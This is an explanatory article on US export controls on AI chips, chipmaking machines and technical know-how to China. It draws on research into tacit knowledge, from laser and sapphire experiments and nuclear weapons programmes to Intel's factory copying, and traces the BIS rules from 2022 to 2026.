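# Export controls on AI technology to China: tools, written instructions and tacit know-how

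## Three forms of technology and how export controls work

Export controls are laws that require a person or company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to a foreign country or recipient. Governments have long used them to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, from adversaries. Since 2018 the United States has also used them to limit China's access to advanced semiconductors (computer chips) and to the artificial intelligence that depends on those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

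Most public argument about the controls concerns objects, such as which Nvidia chips and chipmaking machines may go to China. The rules also cover blueprints, source code and manufacturing recipes, but the purpose of restricting these is less obvious, because engineers learn much of their trade through practice and never write down a good deal of what they learn. If a rival's progress rests on these unwritten skills, the effect of withholding documents depends on what technology consists of and how much of it a licence requirement can cover.

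### Tools, instructions and process knowledge

Dan Wang, a research fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution who spent years studying Chinese technology in China, divides technology into tools, explicit instructions and process knowledge. Wang's 2018 essay *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)* explains the three with a kitchen. The pots, pans and stove are tools, the recipe is an instruction, and process knowledge is what the cook has learned by cooking. Someone who has never cooked will probably not make a good dish, even with a well-equipped kitchen and a very detailed recipe. Wang's book *Breakneck* (2025) repeats the division using a fried egg, in a passage that the blog post *Process knowledge to build manufacturing capabilities* (2025) quotes at length.

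A tool is a machine, chip or program with its maker's know-how built into it, so a user can benefit from that know-how without having it. Written instructions are knowledge in a form that people can copy, such as blueprints, process recipes, source code, patents and scientific papers. Process knowledge, also called tacit knowledge or know-how, is skill that people and teams gain by doing the work and find hard to write down.

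Wang thinks process knowledge matters most, and bases the argument largely on chipmaking. Any firm with enough capital can buy the tools, Wang argues, and the blueprints are hard to follow without the experience that went into them. Wang also argues that people with deep process knowledge naturally produce new tools and patents, while a firm that merely owns tools and patents has no guarantee that it can create more. Wang imagines a country that dismisses its chip engineers, shuts its factories and changes its mind a few years later. It would still have the machines and blueprints, but Wang expects that production would not simply resume, because the workers would have to relearn things. The caretakers of Japan's Ise Grand Shrine seem to have drawn the same lesson, since they tear down the wooden shrine and rebuild it every 20 years so that the older generation can teach the younger one how.

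Some of this knowledge is held by a group rather than by any one person. Wang writes in *Breakneck*, as quoted in Arnold Kling's review for Econlib, that it exists in people's heads and also in "the pattern of their relationships to other technical workers." A company that hires away one good engineer therefore gets some of what the engineer's old team could do, but perhaps not most of it.

The case for ranking process knowledge first is plausible, but the evidence in Wang's essay is thin, and Wang is fairly open about that. Process knowledge is hard to measure, so Wang infers it from results. Chipmaking and aviation remain concentrated in a few countries, and incomes between countries have diverged, even though anyone who can pay can buy advanced machinery. Differences in process knowledge would explain this, but so might differences in capital, government, or the size of the home market.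 Willy Shih has argued in an essay that toolmakers have by now built most process knowledge into their machines. Wang answers this objection with the same observations and concedes that no aggregate statistic readily settles the matter.

A bigger difficulty appears when one carries the ranking over to export controls. Wang was writing about the decline of American manufacturing, in a world where a rich enough firm could buy the tools. Export controls exist to make that false. The Netherlands, for instance, does not let the Dutch firm ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to customers in China. For a company that cannot get the machine, the machine may well be the scarcest thing, however much process knowledge matters to growth in general. (Wang is a critic of the controls, on grounds that go beyond this ranking.)

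### Where the idea comes from

The idea of tacit knowledge is much older than the argument about China. Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) was a Budapest-born physical chemist who turned to philosophy and social science while at the University of Manchester (Smith, 2003, *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) started from ordinary skills such as riding a bicycle, which someone can know how to do without being able to tell how they keep their balance. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi (1966) made the point in a line people still quote: "we can know more than we can tell."

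Polanyi meant this to hold for industry as well as for bicycles. In *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, Beira (2026) describes him as a working technologist who co-owned several patents and contributed to others before taking up the Manchester chair. Beira also collects passages from Polanyi's main book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), in which Polanyi says that even in branches of manufacturing where engineers have put most things into words, such as steel and cloth, efficiency and product quality still depend on some "unspecifiable know-how". Kling's review traces a similar idea in economics from Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1890 that in a district devoted to one industry the mysteries of the trade are "as it were in the air", to Kenneth Arrow's later work on learning by doing.

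Polanyi and Wang make slightly different claims. The cyclist in Polanyi's example cannot state the rule at all. Wang's process knowledge is only "hard to write down", and the essay's examples from chip factories include how to store wafers (the thin discs of silicon on which factories make chips), how to enter a clean room and how much current to use at each stage. Someone could write most of that down, and factories presumably do record a lot of it. Process knowledge therefore includes both skills that are hard to describe and many facts that nobody has recorded yet or that a firm keeps to itself. The difference matters for export controls because the recordable part can undergo codification, which means turning process knowledge into written instructions, data or software. Once a team has codified a trick, a rival can steal, buy or read it, and a government can try to stop the file from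 leaving the country.

### A chip factory and an AI laboratory

The table sorts two workplaces by Wang's division. Both recur throughout the argument over China.

| Form of technology | Chip factory | AI laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer | AI chips; trained models |
| Written instructions | Process recipe: the temperatures, gases, timings and other settings for each step | Research papers; source code |
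| Process knowledge | Engineers who tune the machines and the recipe until most chips on a wafer work | Researchers who can tell which training runs will fail |

Chip factories measure success by yield, the share of working chips on a finished wafer. A new production line may have the right machines and a sound recipe and still produce mostly defective chips. Engineers then look for causes, such as a chamber that runs slightly warm or two steps that interfere with each other. A recipe from another factory gives them a starting point, but its settings suited that factory's machines.

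The equivalent in an AI laboratory is the training run, the long computation that produces a model. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a failed one is expensive. Researchers choose the data and settings beforehand, mostly based on smaller trials, and part of their skill is guessing which small-scale results will hold at full size. Papers tend to describe the run that worked and seldom mention the abandoned attempts that taught the team what to avoid.

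Still, this second column is partly an analogy. Wang's argument is based on manufacturing, where materials can behave in ways that no one could have written down in advance. AI researchers work almost entirely in code and can log every experiment. Their process knowledge may therefore be easier to write down than a chip engineer's, or easier for a rival with enough chips to rebuild by rerunning the experiments.

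Several important things do not fit in one row. Software, the most familiar example, belongs in different rows depending on whether the source code or the compiled program changes hands. Source code is text that a programmer can read and learn from, so it belongs with written instructions. The compiled program behaves like a tool, since an engineer can lay out a chip with design software without knowing how that software works.

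Model weights are even harder to classify. They are the numbers that training produces, and together with the code to run them they make up a working AI model. A file of weights can be copied perfectly, like a document, but nobody can read it like a recipe. A person who runs the model gets its abilities without learning how its makers produced them, so the table lists trained models as tools, although they can be sent abroad as quickly as any other file. In January 2025, BIS wrote its first control on the weights of the most advanced closed models and gave them a code in the "technology" part of its list, alongside technical information. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, records that BIS revoked that control in November 2026.

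Chipmaking machines also blur the division, because the seller's engineers commonly install them, adjust them and teach the buyer's staff to run them. The Congressional Research Service lists training Chinese staff to calibrate such equipment and operate chip design software among the parts of the supply chain that remain open to China. A lawful sale of a tool can therefore include training that gives the buyer's staff the beginnings of process knowledge.

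### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute behind the controls on dual-use items, which are goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The U.S. Code (2020) defines an item as a commodity, software or technology. The Act also gives the President power over certain activities of US persons, meaning US citizens, residents and companies. A control usually requires people to ask permission, so whether it works as a ban depends on how officials respond.

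An American company that wants to sell an etching machine to a chipmaker in China first classifies the machine. BIS keeps a catalogue, the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a short code. According to *Commerce Control List (CCL)*, an official guide for exporters, the list has ten broad categories, each divided into five lettered groups. Group A covers finished equipment and its parts, B covers machines that make or test things, C covers materials, D covers software, and E covers technology.

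Category 3 is electronics, so the code for a chipmaking machine starts with 3B. Software for the machine falls under 3D, and technical information for building the machine falls under 3E. The Bureau of Industry and Security divides each entry into four sections: a heading describing the item, the licence requirements, any exceptions, and a detailed list of what the entry covers. The details matter because a product just short of a technical threshold may need no licence.

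The exporter next checks the destination. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) the exporter compares these with a country chart to determine whether the sale needs a licence. The same machine may need a licence for one country but not for another.

The exporter must also check who the customer is. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the government believes are involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to sell these parties dual-use items on the control list, and often other items. The Congressional Research Service points out that the list works by name, so it can miss subsidiaries and new companies. A BIS rule that would automatically cover any firm at least half owned by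 listed firms is suspended until 10 January 2027.

Finally, some rules apply because of what the customer will do with an item. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a recent example, in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced computing items that go into data centres anywhere in the world if those centres provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also set new licence requirements for sending advanced computing items, and the related software and technology, to five other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

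If the sale needs a licence, the company applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS will normally refuse the licence, while "case-by-case review" leaves officials free to approve it. Switching between these policies can greatly affect trade without any change to the control list. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and by May it had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese firms. BIS can also apply different policies to different technologies sold to the same company. For SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, it restricted technology for making chips at 10 nanometres and below, a label for the more advanced generations of chips, and allowed case-by-case licensing for older ones.

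US export controls also apply outside the United States. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, so that chipmakers in any country need US permission to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei if they use US technology, software or equipment. Most advanced chip factories use some American machines, so the US government has some control over what foreign factories make, even with machines that are already installed.

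The legal categories only partly match Wang's. Commodities are tools and materials, and they are the easiest to regulate because a machine can be identified by its weight and serial number and declared on a customs form. Software has its own category, so regulators don't have to decide whether a program is a tool or a text. The legal definition of "technology" is much narrower than Wang's. It covers the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so it corresponds mainly to written instructions.

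US export control law has always treated technology as more than written documents. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which the 2018 Act largely replaced, defined it as "information and know-how". The text in the U.S. Code (2014) lists blueprints and manuals as tangible forms, and training and technical services as intangible forms. The present regulations also cover information in intangible form, including speech, so an engineer can break the law by explaining controlled technology over the telephone. Two other rules apply more directly to people. The deemed export rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The US persons rule restricts the help that Americans may give to certain foreign activities, even when no controlled item moves.

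All these provisions attach a licence requirement to a specific act, such as shipping a machine, sending a file, giving a lesson or providing help. A Chinese engineer who improves yield by running a Chinese production line for three years has received nothing from anyone, so there is no transaction to license. American rules can affect that kind of learning only indirectly, through the machines, materials and advice available to the engineer.

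### What the controls on China are for

The 2018 Act has broad purposes, which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, summarises as protecting national security and supporting foreign policy and economic objectives. The government has been more specific about China. According to the Congressional Research Service, the stated intent since 2018 has been to restrict China's access to advanced chip technology and its ability to make such chips, and to curtail its access to the computing and AI applications that depend on them. Officials have also wanted to preserve the American lead and slow China's development of competing capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. They cite China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry and its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the state seeks to turn commercial advances to military use. The latest official statement, the Bureau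 of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), adds a commercial aim by committing the United States to promoting American technology around the world for legitimate business while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. These aims can conflict. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales, it argued that they would not help China make advanced chips, but it did not discuss whether the chips would fill gaps in China's computing power, although curtailing China's access to advanced computing is also a stated aim. None of the aims requires that China never acquire a given technology, so a control on documents could count as a success if Chinese engineers took two years longer without the documents than they would have taken with them.

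## Why written instructions often fail to pass on a skill

A document saves more time the further its reader can get without help. Researchers have studied this mostly by following people who tried to copy someone else's equipment or repeat their measurements, and asking what they needed beyond the published account. The best-known study concerns a laser that almost any physics department could afford to build.

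### The TEA laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had managed more than about half that pressure. Physicists soon called it the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins (1974) used the laser in *The TEA Set* to trace how a technique spreads, partly because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked.

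In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked each one for the names of others, then checked the list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

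Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Go-betweens did not help, and Collins was twice told of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the device.

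In a later Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explained how someone could follow a correct circuit diagram and still build a laser that didn't work. The diagram shows a wire running from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Builders who had only the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire so long that its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up next to the electrode.

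Experts also stressed details that turned out not to matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that machinists had to follow them very closely. A laboratory that tried to do this found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins thought the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

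The inventors could not have written a complete guide even if they had wanted to, because they did not yet understand the device. One researcher had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A member of the Canadian laboratory learned only from experience that another group's success depended on the inductance of a transformer, a part that people then considered insignificant.

Much of the trouble in Collins's laser study came from ordinary secrecy, though, so it is weaker evidence that some skills can't be written down than people sometimes take it to be. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what scientists publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." British university groups saw each other as competitors, and some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Collins reports all this and also warns that the case is untypical, because the field was so new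 that few of its skills had become part of a physicist's training. He accepts that a team could reinvent such a laser without reading anything. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

### What people learn from a visit

In the laser study, secrecy, ignorance and manual skill are hard to tell apart. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) separates them, using a measurement that Western physicists had failed to repeat for about 20 years. A team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire has a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Q measures how slowly an object stops ringing after being struck. Physicists wanted a material with such a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, so groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to confirm the result.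 Until the summer of 1999, none of them measured more than about 50 million.

The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate with an electric field and uses a laser to time how long the vibration takes to die away. Energy lost to the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the reading too low.

In 1998 members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q measurement. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999, and the group measured a Q above 100 million after another week of work. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

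Much of what the Glasgow group learned sounds trivial. Checkhov used a very short thread. He pumped out the chamber for about half as long as they did, which left time for more attempts, and he kept changing the set-up by tiny amounts for days when they would have accepted a steady result after a morning. He also preferred fine Chinese silk to the steel wire they had been using, and sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose. (The Glasgow group found that this worked only with some people's skin.)

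The Moscow team had already published part of this. Their book recommends a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and includes a drawing with a short thread. But no words exist for exactly how much grease to use, and a reader could easily assume the drawing is not to scale.

The table lists five kinds of knowledge that Collins says people can pick up through personal contact when the written account lacks them. Some of its examples come from the laser study, which he wrote long before he devised these categories.

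| Kind of knowledge | Why the document lacks it | Example | Could someone write it down? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concealed | The writer keeps a trick back, or the journal has no space | Laser builders who volunteered nothing | Yes, if the holder is willing |
| Mismatched salience | The writer does not realise that the reader needs telling, and the reader does not know what to ask | The length of the thread | Yes, once someone notices the difference |
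| Ostensive | People have to see it, feel it or have someone point to it | The right amount of grease | Not in words, though an instrument might capture some of it |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without knowing that it matters | The transformer in one group's laser | Yes, once the science has caught up |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People can do it without knowing how | Forming sentences in a native language | Disputed |

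Mismatched salience covers most of what insiders leave out because they take it for granted. Ostensive knowledge includes much of what people call a feel for the work. It is by definition hard to put into words, although someone could presumably express some of it as a number by weighing the grease.

Philosophers disagree about the last row. Some expect science to eventually explain every human ability, so that it could be written down. Others think that abilities such as language belong to a society and cannot be explained by studying a single brain. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), reports that Collins came to see an important form of tacit knowledge as located in society, with individuals drawing on it. In a factory, the nearest equivalent is probably a team's shared habits, such as when to stop a machine and whom to call, which new staff learn by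 joining the team. In Collins's view, the sapphire groups did not need to exchange this kind of knowledge because they already shared the broad language of science.

The Glasgow physicists also came home from Moscow believing the Russian result, although they had seen no high readings there. That belief kept them trying through months of failure. Collins therefore suggests that scientists should publish how hard a measurement was, including how many attempts it took and how many it still takes. Otherwise, a reader who expects to succeed within a week may give up too early. This would be easy to write down, but scientists seldom do it, partly because admitting difficulty looks like weakness.

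### Copying the atomic bomb

The spread of nuclear weapons is closer to the situation of a rival government, which usually cannot arrange a friendly laboratory visit. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether the world could lose the ability to make such weapons if designers stopped work and trained no successors. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared their answers with the history of the wartime American project and the programmes that followed. MacKenzie included a version of the study as a chapter in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

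The planners of the American bomb project at first badly underestimated the work involved. By early 1943 physicists understood the principle of the bomb well, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

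The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American plutonium bomb from documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the design at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a rather detailed diagram and description, but no Soviet scientist had taken part in the American project. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, recalled that his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The engineering seems to have caused more trouble than the physics.

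More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they helped compile a manual from memory. Britain still took five years to build its own atomic bomb. Its engineers could not stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

It is hard to know how much of this delay was due to missing know-how, because the Soviet team also needed an entire atomic industry, and Britain had less money for producing plutonium and struggled to get skilled staff released from other parts of its government. The copying also worked, since the first test in every overseas programme seems to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their argument. Fuchs's documents also helped by giving the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

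The interviews are more direct evidence. Designers said that a newcomer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful. The laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines for simulating explosions, but these left out important parts of the physics, and designers relied on experience to know which results to trust. One designer tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic." In production, workers judged whether a metal surface was clean by watching for it to turn shiny and then slightly hazy, which no instrument could detect as well as the eye.

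Some of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had reason to stress how much their judgement mattered. MacKenzie concedes this, and adds that newcomers can bring relevant skills from civilian nuclear power or other military work. They also know from the start that somebody else has done it.

### The cost of moving know-how

Companies often move production technology between countries with both sides trying to make it work. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the cost of transferring know-how between plants in different countries in 26 projects. This included the cost of passing on and absorbing methods of organisation, quality control and manufacturing procedures, but excluded the knowledge already contained in machines, blueprints and technical specifications. von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*,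 reports that these transfer costs averaged 19 per cent of total project costs and ranged from 2 to 59 per cent.

In a typical project, the companies spent nearly a fifth of the budget on know-how that did not come with the equipment or the drawings, but the share varied too widely for the average to be a good guide to any one technology. In the project with the lowest share, the machines and documents must have been nearly enough, while in the one with the highest, transferring know-how took most of the money. These figures are about fifty years old and come from transfers between willing partners. A company that had the documents but no help from the people who wrote them would probably spend more or take longer.

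How much a document helps also depends on the reader's ability. Von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to move to a given place in a form that a given user can use, so the same document can be stickier for one reader than for another. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal had earlier introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for the existing skill that lets an organisation recognise, understand and use outside knowledge. An experienced chipmaker, for example, might save months with a recipe that a new firm could hardly use.

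### Intel's "Copy Exactly!"

The chipmaker Intel had the same difficulty when it moved production between its own factories. Its engineers used to treat each move as a chance to make improvements by buying newer machines, changing suppliers or adjusting the recipe. Managers accepted this as long as the finished chips matched. The approach worked less well as circuits shrank. In one generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to match. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) reviewed an earlier generation at Intel and found that "uncontrolled engineering innovation" could limit output.

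Intel's engineers discovered that air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water affected the chips. In one case, the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. Engineers would not normally think to put the length of a hose in a recipe, and nobody could list every such detail in advance. Intel therefore adopted a method it named "Copy Exactly!", in which a new factory duplicates everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. The company allows a change only when copying is physically impossible, as with the different electricity supply in Europe, or when the advantage is overwhelming.

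Intel's engineers did not like the idea of copying its factories exactly. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk transcribed by Stanford's entrepreneurship centre, a speaker from Intel recalls being asked whether the meeting could vote on it. The speaker agreed but claimed 22 votes, enough to outvote the 21 people in the room. Intel's factories came to share the same equipment, paint and tiles, but many engineers still wanted to tune their own machines.

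After building the copy, engineers check it at four levels. They first match what goes into each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures. Next they compare the results of each step, such as film thickness, then small test structures on the wafer, and finally the finished chips. If a measurement differs, they have to find the cause. They may not compensate by adjusting another setting, because that could disturb something nobody measures. Later improvements go into all the factories together, normally within a week.

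Intel reported that the first two factories to use the method matched the yields of the original development line, and that this later became routine. When a subtle fault appeared in the chips' metal wiring, engineers had few differences to check, and they traced it to a typing error in a recipe within a week. These are the company's own results, with no comparison group, but eliminating a year of mismatched yields is a large improvement.

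Intel wrote a great deal down, and its factories share one set of specifications. But it also bought the same equipment again and had engineers from the development line and the new factory inspect both sites. A competitor with a stolen recipe has no original factory to inspect. If it also cannot buy the same machines, it has to find out for itself which differences matter. Copying a factory this way does not help invent a new process, and Intel does not use the method for development, which needs the freedom to try things.

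### Tacit, or only unwritten?

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray doubt that as much knowledge is tacit as others claim. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), they argue that people often leave knowledge unwritten because writing it down would cost more than it is worth. People have to work out what the experts do, agree on terms and keep the manual up to date, which may be a waste of money if only a few people need the knowledge and can ask a colleague. They also describe groups that seem to work without written rules because everyone absorbed the manual long ago and no longer opens it, which they call a "displaced codebook". They accept that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words, but consider it of little interest for economics.

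Collins's own scheme gives them a good deal of support. Someone could in principle write down knowledge that is concealed, that suffers from mismatched salience or that experts have not yet recognised, and such knowledge accounts for much of what the laser and sapphire groups lacked. The laser literature improved within a few years. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings, instructions for making a special cutting tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. The inventors also gave detailed engineering drawings to two Canadian firms that had bought the rights to make the laser.

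But in the same examples, people still wanted to talk. An American laboratory that set out to follow the detailed article began by telephoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. The Canadian firms received continuing consultancy along with their drawings. In *Note on Productive Knowledge*, Bhidé (2021) combines the two positions. He holds that successful ideas spread through deliberate codification, while the expertise that makes a design workable is often tacit.

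The disagreement can be tested when a company gains more reason to write things down, for example because it plans to go from one factory to ten or its best engineers are about to retire. Von Hippel reasons that firms have more incentive to make information easy to move when they expect to move it often. If Cowan, David and Foray are right, such a firm should produce better manuals, measurements and software, its transfer costs should keep falling, and outsiders who get the documents should begin to succeed without ever meeting the people who wrote them. Collins and Polanyi would also expect more documents, but they would expect the savings to run out, because instructions always rely on some skill that the reader must already have, and because new techniques keep arriving before anyone understands them well enough to describe them.

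Few studies follow a technology for long enough to see which happens. The designer who could not write the textbook supports Collins and Polanyi, but that was one attempt, in a field where each new test could change what belonged in it. A larger test would be a country that suddenly gained access to foreign technical writing, as Japan did in the nineteenth century. People may also avoid the problem by putting the know-how into a machine. One British laboratory bought a TEA laser after failing to build one.

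Cowan, David and Foray are probably right that most of the missing details in these cases could have been written down. The writers could have told readers in one sentence to keep the wire short, and in another to shorten the thread. It was harder to discover that readers needed to be told. The Glasgow physicists found out by working beside someone who did it differently, and Intel's engineers by comparing two factories that should have given the same results. A rival working only from documents can do neither, so it has to find the missing details by trial and error.

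## Controls on chips and chipmaking machines

A government that blocks the export of a tool also withholds the know-how built into it. Tools are the easiest form of technology to control because officials can count them and have few sellers to watch. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. *Where the Chips Fall*, an account of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts their 2023 market shares at 53 per cent for SK Hynix, 38 per cent for Samsung and 9 per cent for Micron.

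Chipmaking machines also need spare parts, software updates and repairs after they are sold. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Netherlands now requires ASML to get a licence before servicing the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines it has already sold to China. However, the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that wants tighter controls, cites a Financial Times report that Chinese factories upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, well enough to keep producing 7-nanometre chips. The committee also notes that American inspectors need Beijing's permission to check where a machine ended up, and that getting it can take months.

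### A chip and a chipmaking machine

Buyers of AI chips can use their computing power once they have installed them in a data centre and loaded the maker's software. Running thousands of chips together takes skill, but it doesn't require knowing how to make them. A chipmaking machine is much less useful on arrival, because it performs only one of hundreds of steps and produces working chips only in a factory whose engineers can tune it along with the rest of the production line.

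A ban on chips reduces a rival's computing power fairly soon, while a ban on chipmaking machines mostly affects how many chips its factories can make some years later. AI chips go out of date quickly, but a machine can run for many years, and the staff get better at using it. Refusing to sell a machine therefore deprives the rival of that practice as well as the chips the machine would have made.

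Chips are much easier to smuggle than chipmaking machines. A few servers fit in a van, and once they are running they need little from Nvidia. An EUV machine is enormous and needs specialists to install it. The ban on chips has clearly not held, but the House committee says the ban on selling EUV machines to China, which Washington arranged with the Dutch government in 2019, has.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

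Before October 2022 the United States mostly restricted named Chinese companies. BIS then restricted whole categories of technology for all of China. It required licences for the most powerful AI chips, for machines that make advanced chips, and for almost anything American going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. *Where the Chips Fall* describes each control as blocking a way around the previous one. The controls on machines were meant to stop China from making the chips it could not buy, and the controls on components were meant to stop it from building its own machines.

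The chip rule required a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used.

In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion, because sellers could easily adjust it. It also lowered the processing threshold to 1,600 for chips with a high density of processing power, measured as processing power divided by chip area. Without the density rule, a company could have sold a larger number of small chips instead. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power but very fast memory, and was well suited to running trained models.

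In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked in layers next to the processor. With slower memory, an expensive processor spends much of its time waiting for data. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that this memory accounts for about half of the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. The rule blocked exports to China of any stack that moves more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. Only HBM2, a type from 2016, fell below this limit, and sellers could not supply it for use in AI chips either. The main target was Huawei, whose Ascend AI chips used memory from Samsung.

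The December 2024 rules also covered more machines. Selling a machine to China always requires a licence if the machine is useful only for advanced chips. If it can make older chips too, BIS's restrictions depend on which factory is buying it and for what purpose. This lets American firms keep selling to makers of ordinary chips, but it relies on the buyer's honesty. CSIS's industry sources said that Chinese chipmakers had set up networks of shell companies to deceive exporters. In one case, a bridge joined an advanced SMIC factory to an older one, and an automatic track carried wafers between them, so a machine lawfully sold to the older factory could be used for advanced chips. BIS now warns exporters to look for such connections.

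Controls on chip-design software have been less consistent. Nearly all advanced designers use programs from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. In 2023 BIS extended its controls to Chinese design firms that use American programs, which observers took as an attempt to stop those firms from sending advanced designs to factories abroad. In May 2025 it reportedly sent all three suppliers letters requiring licences for sales to China, then lifted the requirement in July during trade talks. The Congressional Research Service still lists design software as largely open to China. A ban would probably work slowly, since a designer can keep using the installed version until it no longer suits the latest factories.

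The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 relaxed the controls. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, it allows case-by-case licences for chips with a processing score below 21,000, more than four times BIS's original 2022 threshold. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* limits this to chips already on sale in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test them first, and China may receive no more than half of the total. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they must pass through the United States before going to China, and the US government collects 25 per cent of the proceeds on the way. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial if a seller ships the same chips to China from anywhere else.

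As of November 2026, an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese government approval. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China. Beijing seems to want to protect demand for Huawei's chips and to press for better American ones. Chinese policy has lately restricted H200 imports more than American export controls have.

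### How American law reaches foreign-made tools

ASML is Dutch, Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean. American law can apply to their products in three ways.

The oldest test requires an American licence for a foreign product if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of the product's value, usually 25 per cent. For some products, any amount is enough.

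The foreign direct product rule can cover products made outside the United States if they were made with American technology. Samsung and SK Hynix use American machines in their factories, so the December 2024 ban on memory covers them as well as Micron. The 2020 restriction on making chips for Huawei worked the same way and cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

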